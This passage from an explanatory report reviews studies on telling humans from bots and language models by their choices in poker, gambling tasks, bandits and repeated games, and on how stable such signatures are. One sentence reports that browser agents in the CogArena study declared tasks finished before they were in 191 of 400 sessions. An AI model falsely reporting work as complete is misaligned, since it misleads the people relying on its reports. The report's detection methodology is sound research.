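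The network was also a weak predictor of whether a player would win, and was right 58% of the time. At the study's folding rates, an average of about 1.6 players stay in each hand and one of them wins, so guessing that everyone who stays in will win would be right about 62% of the time. Guessing that each of the six players will lose would be right 83% of the time. The network beats these guesses only if its test set had roughly equal numbers of wins and losses.

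The fit can spread an error from any source across both parameters, ω and λ. The two moved in the same direction in all four comparisons with the neutral state, as they tend to when λ absorbs changes in the scale of utility.

Pooling the professionals creates a different problem. Players who fold less play and lose more hands, so they make more of the decisions that follow a loss. Suppose one person plays 20% of hands and another plays 35%, and each loses 40% of the hands they play. Together they play 29.5% of the hands that follow a loss and 27.2% of the rest, though neither has changed how often they play. This would push the pooled ω down after both losses and wins, as happened with the humans. Pluribus, as a single player, would not show the effect, so pooling alone could create a difference between the program and the people. However, the humans' actual folding rate went up, so something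 else, perhaps the seating, must have outweighed this effect.

### The authors' defence

Haaf and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions of chances and amounts were weak enough to cause concern. They argue that the same errors apply to every hand and should largely cancel when they compare one state with another, so at least the direction of the changes is meaningful. They say this would fail if players faced systematically different choices after wins and losses, but they found no meaningful variation in the distributions.

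Their breakdown of the hands suggests otherwise for Pluribus. Playing was worse than folding by an average of 0.062 units of utility in the neutral state, 0.049 after a loss and 0.039 after a win. The share of decisions where the better option depended on ω rose from 21% to 24% after either a win or a loss. A mix this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The change made playing more attractive, so it can't explain why Pluribus folded more, but it means the errors need not cancel.

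The researchers also argue that they controlled for the obvious things a player would consider, including opponents' bets, but those bets entered only through the regressions for the amounts at stake. They checked for the fault in which a higher ω predicts more risk-taking, and found that it affected fewer than 15% of the choices at their estimated values. This is reassuring about that fault, but it doesn't address the problem of comparing λ between players or the effect of correct folds on ω.

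The researchers did not train a classifier. They said they were working on a way to categorise the players in this dataset, but no published test seems to have followed. The hands include only one program, Pluribus, so they could not have given a detection rate for programs in general.

### How people play after a loss

Another study, *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (Smith, Levere and Kurtzman, 2009), found that experienced players usually became less cautious after losing a big pot, apparently hoping to win their money back. The finance blog The Irrelevant Investor quotes a book by the economist Allison Schrager on what appears to be the same study. According to Schrager, it covered more than 500,000 online hands, and about two-thirds of the players folded less after a loss than after a win.

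That is a clear tendency in a group but weak evidence about any one account. A program with no memory also has about an even chance of appearing looser after losses, so that result is only about a third more probable for a person than for such a program. A large change in one account would be more informative.

Smith and colleagues compared play after a loss with play after a win. This has an advantage over comparing either with play after a neutral hand, because the player has just contested a pot in both cases, so some of the differences in seating and opponents cancel out. In the same comparison of the Pluribus estimates, the humans' ω is almost the same after a loss (0.07) as after a win (0.06), while Pluribus's is 1.21 after a loss and 0.43 after a win. Pluribus therefore appears to respond strongly to the previous result even though it has no memory, while the humans appear to hardly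 respond at all.

The professionals may have had little reason to respond to their losses. A loss counted if it was more than $100, the size of the big blind, in a game where players could bet up to $10,000. These were not real dollars, and Brown and Sandholm paid the professionals between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their overall performance. A better test would study players who have just lost a large pot of their own money.

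The result of the last hand may also be the wrong thing to measure. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, looked at whether frequent online players were ahead or behind over a whole session. Players who were behind kept going and played more aggressively, while those ahead tended to reduce their effort and take fewer risks. The humans in the Pluribus study, by contrast, had a lower ω after a win, which would mean they took more risks. An observer who looks only at the last hand could miss a player who grows steadily more reckless over an evening, because that player would behave much the same after small wins and small losses.

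People also differ in the direction of their response. In *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, Lambrecht (2023, revised 2025) studied short two-player online poker tournaments. Lambrecht tested whether being ahead or behind affected when each of the most frequent players, 623 across three versions of the game, ended a session by taking a break of more than an hour. Of these players, 78 were more likely to stop when ahead and 51 when behind, while the other 494 showed no clear pattern. If nobody had responded to being ahead or behind, the test would have picked out about six players by mistake, so most of the 129 responses were probably real. Because they went in opposite directions, averaging over all players would have hidden much of them.

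A change after a loss isn't always emotional, either. Lambrecht chose tournaments because each one brings a new opponent. In ordinary poker, the same people often stay at the table, and their past hands can help predict how they will play. In the Pluribus match, each professional kept the same alias throughout so that the players could study one another's habits. Someone who plays differently after losing to a bluff may have learned something about the bluffer. The change would still distinguish that person from a program with no memory, but it would not show that they were on tilt.

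### A better test

An observer can avoid most of these problems by comparing how often the player folds after a loss and after a win, without estimating ω or λ. The comparison should use hands where the player had the same seat, held similar cards and faced the same bets. Averaging the difference over many such situations estimates the response without relying on a model of utility or a guess at the chance of winning. If there are enough hands, the observer can also match on the opponents at the table.

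The observer should run the same analysis on a program known to have no memory, ideally one that played at the same tables. Any response the program appears to show comes from the method or from the other players, so a person's response has to be clearly larger to count as evidence. Pluribus could serve as this control, but a language model with earlier hands in its prompt could not, because the prompt acts as memory.

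If no suitable program is available, the observer can use the record itself as a control. Within each group of matching hands, a computer randomly shuffles the labels "after a loss" and "after a win", then repeats the analysis. Doing this a thousand times shows how large a response tends to appear by chance. Lambrecht used a similar method to study profits, shuffling each player's matches 99 times while preserving the player's session lengths and win rate. Shuffling can't reveal a difference that the matching has missed, such as opponents becoming more aggressive after a big pot, so a real program is still the better control.

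The analysis also has to be done person by person, which makes the estimates much less precise. The 13 professionals made an average of about 440 decisions each after a loss and 490 after a win. For a typical player, a change in folding of less than about 6 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance, even before any matching. Haaf and colleagues also list 25 pairs of game files where the players' names don't agree, and suspect that some are wrong. The names need to be corrected first, because errors in them matter little for a pooled average but could ruin an estimate for one person.

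An account that clearly responds to its results is probably not a program with a fixed strategy, though it could be a program that learns. But an account that shows no response could easily belong to a person, since about four in five of Lambrecht's frequent players showed no clear response to their results when deciding when to stop.

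## How language models' repeated choices differ from people's

A language model in a repeated game usually receives its earlier choices and their results in the prompt, so it can respond to them, unlike Pluribus, which kept no record of earlier hands. The observer therefore has to judge whether the model responds as people do. Researchers have compared language models with people in gambling tasks and repeated games, often by fitting the same learning model to the choices of both.

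### A simple learning model

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, X and Y, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The player keeps a value V for each machine, which is an estimate of what it pays. After each play, the player moves the value of the machine just used towards the result r:

new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The difference r − V is the surprise, and the learning rate α is the fraction of it that the player adds to V. When α = 0, the player never learns, and when α = 1, only the latest result counts. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner model.

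The player then chooses with the same kind of formula as in the random utility model:

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × X's lead))

X's lead is its value minus Y's value, plus a bonus if the player chose X last time or minus the same bonus if the player chose Y. The bonus measures stickiness, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the outcome. As before, a low λ means more random choices.

Suppose both values start at 0.5, and a player picks X five times in a row. The table gives the chance that each of four players would pick X again after each result.

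| Result on X | Slow learner (α = 0.2, λ = 5) | Fast learner (α = 0.8, λ = 5) | Sticky slow learner (bonus 0.4) | Random fast learner (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 62% | 88% | 92% | 60% |
| Win | 71% | 92% | 95% | 62% |
| Loss | 55% | 18% | 90% | 42% |
| Win | 66% | 85% | 94% | 58% |
| Loss | 51% | 16% | 89% | 42% |
| **Average win-stay rate** | 67% | 88% | 94% | 60% |
| **Average lose-shift rate** | 47% | 83% | 11% | 58% |

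The fast learner reacts strongly to each result, while the sticky player hardly reacts to losses. But a low lose-shift rate does not prove stickiness. If a player with no stickiness has α = 0.05 and λ = 20, and X's value has risen to 0.75, that player will still pick X 99% of the time after one more loss. To tell stickiness from a learned preference, the observer needs choices made before one machine's value is well above the other's.

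### Gambling tasks

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compares 120 people, mostly students aged about 20, with five models from 2024 and early 2025 on the Iowa Gambling Task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 120 times, and each game lasted 80 draws. All five models outscored people. In the last ten draws, people still took 38% of their cards from the two losing decks, while GPT-4o took 29% and the other four models took less than 5%.

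The researchers report a higher "learning rate" for every model than for people, but this is not the α defined above. Their learning rate is the fraction of each deck's value that carries over from one draw to the next, so a higher rate means slower forgetting. It averaged 0.71 for people and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1. At those rates, a penalty would keep about 3% of its original weight after ten draws for people and about 80% for DeepSeek-R1. The difference may have little to do with how the models learn. The prompt listed every earlier draw and its result, while people had to remember them, so people who kept notes might have rates similar to the models'.

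The models also reacted more to the size of a result than people did. A penalty ten times as large as another counted about twice as much for the average person and about nine times as much for GPT-4o.

According to the researchers, all five models also chose more deterministically than people. The difference was large for o4-mini, whose consistency averaged 0.90, compared with 0.41 for people. Gemini also averaged 0.41, but its result was still statistically significant because a few very consistent people had raised the human average, and the typical person scored only 0.35.

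The study's rank comparisons between groups convert directly into AUCs, which show how well each measure would classify individuals. The AUC for consistency ranges from 0.61 for Gemini to 0.92 for o4-mini. The overall score does better, with AUCs of 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.92 to 0.95 for the others. Sensitivity to the size of results seems to separate models from people perfectly, because every run of every model scored above every person.

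That last figure probably overstates how well an observer could tell people from models. The researchers used a hierarchical fit, which pulls each player's estimate towards the average of a group. Each model's runs have such similar estimates that the researchers probably fitted each model as a separate group. An observer with one unlabelled account would not know which group to put it in. The overall score needs no fitting, so its AUC is more trustworthy, although experienced gamblers would be harder to tell from the models than these students were.

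The same researchers gave another 120 people and the same models the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players know the odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player guesses the colour of the box and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. People bet more as the odds improved. The models changed their bets much less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds, Claude always bet more than 60%, and GPT-4o generally bet less than half. Gemini usually bet under 30%, though it raised its bets when the odds were very good. Some models took more risk than people and others took less, so risk-taking alone could not identify a language model, but failing to adjust bets to the odds might.

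This test would not identify every program, because a program can also raise its bets with the odds, as people did. For example, a program that maximised the logarithm of its points, a sensible rule for anyone who reinvests their winnings, would choose the 25% bet when six boxes in ten were the better colour and the 75% bet when nine were.

### Persistent or random?

Researchers call slot-machine tasks "bandits", after the one-armed bandit. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on two machines called Planet X and Planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 choices in each condition, giving each choice as a single letter.

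In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, so neither was a better choice. The models almost always tried planet X first, and an early win was often enough to keep them on the same planet. At the least random output setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

Average choice rates don't show this difference between DeepSeek and people. At one setting, DeepSeek chose X 50% of the time on average, close to the 49% that an earlier study found for people. But the standard deviation between games was 45 percentage points for DeepSeek and 18 for people. In most of its games, DeepSeek chose X nearly every time or Y nearly every time.

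This is one of the few results that could help classify an individual. A rule that flagged players who pick one planet at least four times in five would catch 90–97% of these models' games. It would also wrongly flag about 10% of people, if people's shares follow a bell curve. But the human figures come from a different experiment, and an operator can make a model's output more random. When the randomness setting was at its highest and one planet was better than the other, Gemini switched after 51% of losses.

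When planet X paid off 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models picked X in 95–98% of choices at the least random setting. They also tended to try X first, so this does not show that they learned which planet was better. Swapping the payoffs would have distinguished learning from a habit of choosing X.

Wang and colleagues fitted the simple learning model, without stickiness, and found low learning rates and values of λ close to 5, the highest they allowed. They interpret this as real determinism rather than an effect of the limit. But even λ = 5 predicts too much switching. In the condition with equal payoffs, the favoured planet's value settles near 0.25, while an untried planet stays at its starting value of 0. The fitted model then predicts a switch about 22% of the time, compared with the 3% seen after losses. Either the true λ is well above 5 or the language models are sticky, which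 the researchers leave for future work.

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did include stickiness and reached a different conclusion. Their formula also gives a bonus to options the player knows little about, which separates directed exploration (trying an option to learn about it) from random exploration. They compared 45 people with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on a two-machine task with ten choices per game. Without step-by-step reasoning, these models chose more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration or stickiness.

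Reasoning brought the models closer to people. With more reasoning, o3-mini even became less random than people and explored in a more directed way. This may explain part of the disagreement with the Iowa study, in which every model had to write out its reasons before choosing, but not the disagreement with the bandit study, where models answered with one letter and still hardly ever switched. The tasks also differed. The two machines in Zhang and colleagues' task usually had clearly different payoffs, so a player could often find the better one after trying each once.

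The raw choices of people and models were also more alike than the fitted parameters suggest. People picked the machine with the better results so far 89% of the time, the models without reasoning 90–91%, and three standard bandit algorithms 88–91%. The difference is in how the formula accounts for the other choices, so an observer would need enough of them to estimate several parameters. All three algorithms appeared sticky, though none has a rule that favours repetition. They repeat choices because the option that looks best usually still looks best after one more result.

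In a harder task, 31 people made 300 choices between four machines whose payoffs drifted over time. People came closer than any model or algorithm to the payoff from always picking the best machine. Reasoning models came closest to people, but they chose more randomly and did almost no effective directed exploration. Each model played only 15 games, and Zhang and colleagues compare group averages, so the results give no error rate for classifying an individual.

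### Rock-paper-scissors

Unlike a slot machine, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors can react to the player's choices. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models from 2024 and early 2025 play 50-round games against one another, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

After a loss, many models usually played the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70% of the time. People varied more. Some repeated a move after winning and changed after losing, while others did the opposite.

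This comparison covers only the 63 of 126 model runs and 36 of 90 people whose moves clearly depended on the previous result. An observer who labeled all these players as models would correctly identify half the model runs but mislabel 40% of the people. The direction of a player's response to the previous result might separate the two groups better, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many individual people reacted as the models did.

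Players also faced two simple bots, and the dominant reaction seems to explain much of the results. One bot tended to repeat a winning move. If it beat rock with paper, it usually played paper again, and a model that switched to scissors won. The other bot tended to switch from a winning paper to rock, so a model that switched to scissors lost again and often kept losing. On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.4 behind the second, while people beat both. DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 wins behind the second bot.

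A later study, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), found that the stronger models adapted better than people. The researchers used an earlier dataset of 411 people who had each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B through the same games. Against the bots with fixed patterns, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. GPT-OSS-120B got worse as the games went on.

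To explain the difference, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes small programs, tests how well they predict the recorded moves, and keeps improving the best ones. For each kind of player, they picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the Gemini models keep a table of how often each move follows each other move, and the program for GPT-5.1 keeps a more detailed table. For example, a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so simple counts can't predict its next move, but a table of which move follows which can.

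The newer models' success shows that the rigid reactions of 2024 are not permanent in language models. The newer models' games were also easier to learn from, because they had up to 300 rounds instead of 50 and the bots kept to their patterns more reliably. Wang and colleagues note that their human program describes average play, so an expert might track opponents in more detail. An observer could test whether the human program or a model's program better predicts an unlabelled player's moves, but the researchers did not try classifying players this way.

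### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Zheng and colleagues ran the same six models through an experiment first done with students. Players knew how many rounds they would play in some sessions, while in others the game continued after each round with a fixed probability.

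With a 75% chance of continuing, the models cooperated in 37.8% of choices and people in 37.6%. This close match comes from averaging very different models, of which only GPT-4o was close to the human average. Claude 3.5 cooperated 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 66%, GPT-4o 37%, DeepSeek-V3 14%, o1 4% and DeepSeek-R1 1%.

The wording of the rules affected some models but not people. A game with no chance of continuing after the first round is the same as a game announced as one round long. People cooperated about 10% of the time under both descriptions. Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time when the prompt announced one round and 100% when it gave a zero chance of continuing. For Claude 3.7, the figures were 25% and 63%. Each percentage seems to rest on only 32 choices, but the differences are too large to be chance.

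Older comparisons often found language models more cooperative than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-round games and people in 37%. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, so this does not hold for language models in general.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether cooperation depends on keeping the same partner. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. None of five small open models showed a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from 2024, cooperated in every round of both versions. A person might do that with a trusted partner, but it would be odd with a series of strangers.

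### Why one answer is not enough

A model can give a humanlike answer to one question and an unusual answer to a slightly different one. Huang, Chen and colleagues showed this with the St. Petersburg game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026). Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The average is therefore infinite, but people usually offer only a small amount to play.

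The researchers asked 28 models to state the most they would pay. The newest, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were from spring 2026. At the more random of two output settings, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. Based on this question alone, most of them could be mistaken for people.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the average payoff $21, and 26 of the 28 models offered that amount. The shortened game can never pay more than the original, so a player who would pay at most $10 for the original should not pay $21 for the shortened one. Many models' offers were therefore inconsistent. The models most likely calculated the average payoff when it was finite and offered a sensible-sounding amount when it was not.

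Other variations had weaker effects. When the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times, 13 of the 28 models offered exactly $100 a game, the most they could afford if they played every game. Telling the models to imagine being human increased the number of responses the researchers classed as human-like from 13 to 27 out of 112, but left 73 in the same class as before. Training a model on human choices may change its responses more than an instruction does.

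Huang and colleagues did not give the same questions to people, so the classes come from earlier research on how people treat risk. Some people would also work out the $21 and offer it. Nobody knows how many, so an observer can't yet calculate a false-alarm rate. Most of the models answered with their reasoning mode off. Still, the pair of questions is much more informative than either question alone. An observer who can't set the questions can look for similar pairs in an ordinary record, such as two hands that differ only in the size of the pot.

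### What browser agents reproduce

Most of these studies gave the models a text description of the task. *CogArena*, published in October 2026, instead had agents complete ten experiments in a web browser, clicking and typing as online participants do. It ran four cheaper models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 nano) ten times on each experiment, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once on each.

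The agents reproduced some human patterns in every session that had enough data to test them. They preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they cooperated after their opponent did. They never recognised previously seen images above chance. In a foraging task, no session clearly showed the human tendency to stay longer at one source of rewards when it takes longer to reach the next.

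The agents showed 66% of the human biases and preferences that could be tested, but only 31% of the patterns that go with doing a task well. Checking for the usual human preferences would therefore miss most of these agents. Screening for poor performance would catch more of them, but it would also catch careless people, and it will work less well as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol already reproduced more of the human patterns than the four cheaper models on average, although one run per task is weak evidence.

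In 191 of the 400 sessions with the cheaper models, the agent declared the task finished before it was. An experimenter would notice this at once, but it wouldn't prove that the participant was an algorithm, because people drop out of online studies too.

No people have taken these versions of the tasks, so nobody knows how many would show each pattern. The benchmark counts a pattern as reproduced only if it is statistically significant within a session, and many people might fail that test as well.

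### Comparing accounts with one another

In several of these studies, runs of the same model resembled one another more than people did. In the Iowa task, decks C and D pay the same in the long run, and in the last ten draws people took about equal numbers of cards from each. Claude 3.5 took 88% of its cards from D, while o4-mini took 80% from C.

This lack of variety helps an observer tell models from people only when the observer can compare several accounts, because plenty of people also have a favourite deck. If people are equally likely to favour either deck, six unrelated people will all favour the same one only once in 32 times, while six accounts run on Claude 3.5 would probably do so almost every time.

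But a model does not always make the same choices from one run to the next. When the two planets gave equal rewards, DeepSeek stuck to X in some games and to Y in others. In the browser experiments, 60 of 139 combinations of a model and a human pattern passed the test in some sessions and failed it in others. Someone who runs several accounts can also use a different model for each. Equal numbers of accounts on Claude 3.5 and o4-mini would together take 52% of their cards from D and 45% from C, nearly as even a split as people's.

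## Checking whether a signature is stable

Most of the differences between people and programs described so far come from single experiments, in which particular versions of a program played one game for a short time. An observer needs to know whether such a difference lasts before using it to judge other accounts.

A signature is stable over time if the same decision-maker shows it again on the same task weeks later. It is stable across tasks if, for example, a player who is cautious at poker is also cautious with investments. It is stable across settings if the player stays equally cautious at poker when the opponents or stakes change. Programs also need a check across configurations, because an operator can change a model's prompt, output randomness or version.

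An estimate can also change when the decision-maker hasn't changed, as with Pluribus's apparent shift after losses. Any check therefore has to allow for how much estimates vary by chance.

### Measuring stability

Researchers usually measure stability over time with the test-retest correlation. They test the same people twice and calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree, where 1 is a perfect match in relative position and 0 is no relationship. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) gives the usual gap between tests as one to two weeks. The conventional standard for a reliable measure is 0.8.

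Suppose four people play a slot-machine game, and an observer records how often each switches machines after a loss. The table gives their rates in a first session and in three possible second sessions.

| Player | First session | Second session: steady | Second session: reshuffled | Second session: all lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 49% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 48% | 64% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 62% | 45% | 50% |
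| D | 70% | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Correlation with first session | | 0.97 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation | | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The correlation in the last column is perfect because the gaps between the players' rates have not changed, even though all four rates have fallen by 10 points. An observer who flagged anyone below 45% as a program would have wrongly flagged one of these people in the first session and two in the second.

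The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between players rather than from changes between sessions. It can detect a fall in scores between sessions, but some versions ignore a change that all players share, so it matters which version a study used.

The same calculation works for the other kinds of stability, with tasks, opponents or prompts in place of sessions. Zhu and colleagues give 0.5 as a conventional minimum correlation between two tasks that are supposed to measure the same trait.

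### Six language models at the poker table

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested stability across settings by having language models play no-limit Texas Hold'em: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. At first, six copies of one model filled each table, with 1,000 chips each and a big blind of 10. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands. The researchers counted how often each model chose to put chips in before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage.

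Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek entered about 18% to 23% of hands and raised in about 6% to 15%. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in about 21%. Claude and MiMo were in between. The researchers report that these gaps were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model. But an observer with only 100 hands from one account could confuse the three cautious models, because chance alone typically moves a 20% rate by about 4 points.

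The agreement between sessions is weak evidence of stability over time. The prompt described only the current state of the game, so the models had no record of earlier hands, and the 30 sessions were essentially repeats of one fixed procedure. Repeating them some months later would have been a better test.

The researchers then seated the six different models together for another 30 sessions. Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and MiMo showed no statistically significant change in either rate, although a test of this size could miss a shift of a point or two. The two extremes moved further apart, as GPT-5.4 entered and raised more often than before and Gemini did both less often.

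The models' results changed much more than their choices did. At a table of identical copies, each copy wins about a sixth of the hands. When different models played together, GPT-5.4 won 31% and Gemini 8%. Qwen's share fell from 17% to 12%, although its entry rate did not clearly change. A signature based on the share of hands won would therefore depend heavily on who else was playing.

To test higher stakes, Rong and colleagues raised the big blind from 10 to 50, 100 and then 200 chips, while keeping the starting stacks at 1,000. They again ran 30 sessions at each level, with six copies of one model playing each other. The table gives the average change per step, in percentage points.

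| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Over the three steps, DeepSeek's entry rate fell by about 12 points, at least half its starting value. An observer who had learned to recognise DeepSeek at low stakes would probably not recognise it at high ones. The researchers treat the change as a response to risk, but higher blinds also change which hands are worth playing. A player with only five big blinds to bet has few options after the first round. Some of the change may therefore be strategy rather than caution.

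In the last experiment, one player started with 500 or 100 chips while the others kept 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands when short of chips, MiMo most noticeably. GPT-5.4 still entered fairly often but raised less at 100 chips, and Gemini again hardly changed. These conditions had only 10 sessions each, so chance could easily produce differences of about 3 points.

The study has no human comparison group, so it only separates models from one another. The professionals who played Pluribus stayed in about 27% of hands, though this was counted slightly differently. That rate is well within the models' range, so entry rates alone would not distinguish those professionals from these models. The study also used a single prompt, which told the models to consider their position and the odds. Another prompt might have given them different profiles.

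### Risk attitude across three tasks

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested whether risk attitudes were stable across tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and divided money among investments of low, medium and high volatility. In each task, they also rated the danger from 0 to 100.

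The researchers placed every decision on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive, then fitted a curve that gives the expected decision at each danger rating. The curve's average height measures risk attitude, and its slope measures how strongly decisions respond to danger. These measures distinguish a player who sees little danger from one who sees it and takes the risk anyway.

Most of the models were consistent within a task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar danger ratings, it made the same decision 99.7% of the time on average. Grok 4 did so 80% of the time on average, and only 66% of the time in the medical task. Qwen3-Max made consistent decisions, but its danger ratings for the same drone conditions had a standard deviation of about half their average.

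Five of the six models came in the same order on every task, from most cautious to most aggressive: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. With all six included, the rank correlation is perfect between the medical and investment tasks but only 0.33 between either one and the drone task.

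Sun and colleagues get perfect agreement on all three tasks by leaving out Grok 4, a choice they could only make after seeing the results. But the pattern is unlikely to be luck. Three random orderings of five models have a 1 in 14,400 chance of matching exactly, or at most about 1 in 2,400 if the researchers could drop any one of the six.

Although the models ranked in a stable order, their scores differed between tasks, so a cutoff from the investment task could be wrong for the drone task. The slopes did not keep a stable order, so a model's responsiveness to danger in one task is a poor guide to its responsiveness in another.

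People's risk attitudes ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the models clustered in a narrow band near the middle. Many people were in the same band, so risk attitude is a poor way to identify a model. A player with an extreme attitude is more likely to be a person, unless someone has told a model to be bold or timid. The human range may look wider than it is, because people had at most 15 minutes per task while each model did 100 trials, so the human estimates probably contain more random error. Sun and colleagues do not report whether individual people kept their order across the tasks, so we can't tell from the study whether models are more consistent than people.

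### How stable people are

Other researchers have often measured how stable people's risk attitudes are. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of three types: questions about how willing people are to take risks, questions about how often they do risky things (such as smoking or gambling), and behavioural tasks in which people make choices, usually between gambles. In the table, reliability is the estimated share of the differences between people that is not due to random error.

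| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported willingness | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Correlations between different types of evidence averaged about 0.1 or less. A record of choices is the least reliable type, and it is a poor guide to how the person would describe their own attitude to risk.

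*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) found even less agreement in a single large study that gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. The behavioural measures had an average correlation of 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with self-reported willingness to take risks. Ranking everyone by their average position across the behavioural measures gave almost the same result as random ranks would have produced.

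Low correlations could mean that each task measures something different, or that the tasks measure the same trait badly. Collecting more choices would help only in the second case, by reducing random error. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. They also report that the behavioural measures in Frey and colleagues' study had retest correlations of 0.29 to 0.63 over six months. Even if every task were as unreliable as the worst one, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.28.

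The tasks seem more likely to measure partly different things than to share a trait, so more poker hands would not help much in predicting how someone invests. The meta-analysis found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Applying the same correction to its averages gives 0.8, which would suggest a shared trait, but those two averages come from different sets of measures.

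On a single task, people can be much more stable. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart. In a gambling task, the ICC was 0.78 for risk aversion and 0.80 for consistency. Mkrtchian and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly found lower figures. They also first found the point where each person was indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount, then offered choices around it. An observer of a poker account cannot tailor choices this way.

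Even in this study, people were on average less risk-averse and more consistent in the second session. Practice can have much larger effects in other tasks. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's estimated sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled within three days, then levelled off. A threshold based on beginners' choices may therefore be wrong for the same people a week later.

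Responses to outcomes were less stable than risk aversion. Mkrtchian and colleagues' participants also chose among four slot machines whose payoffs drifted. The ICC for how often they repeated a choice was 0.46 after a win and 0.54 after a loss. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports ICCs from about 0.1 to 0.5 over six weeks for two kinds of exploration in three such games.

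Some of this instability seems to be real change in people. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found poor to moderate reliability for learning parameters, although simulations indicated that the method would have found good reliability in stable participants.

A test that detects programs can still work when individuals change, as long as the overall range of human scores stays the same. But unreliable scores widen that range. Suppose the true risk attitudes of people and programs follow bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart. Perfect measurement would give an AUC of 0.92. With a reliability of 0.25 in both groups, random error doubles the spread of the scores, and the AUC falls to 0.76.

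Comparing an account with its own past is also risky because the same person can choose differently over time. If the account's estimated risk aversion changes sharply between March and April, a program may have taken over, but ordinary human variation could also explain the change.

### Prompts, sampling settings and versions

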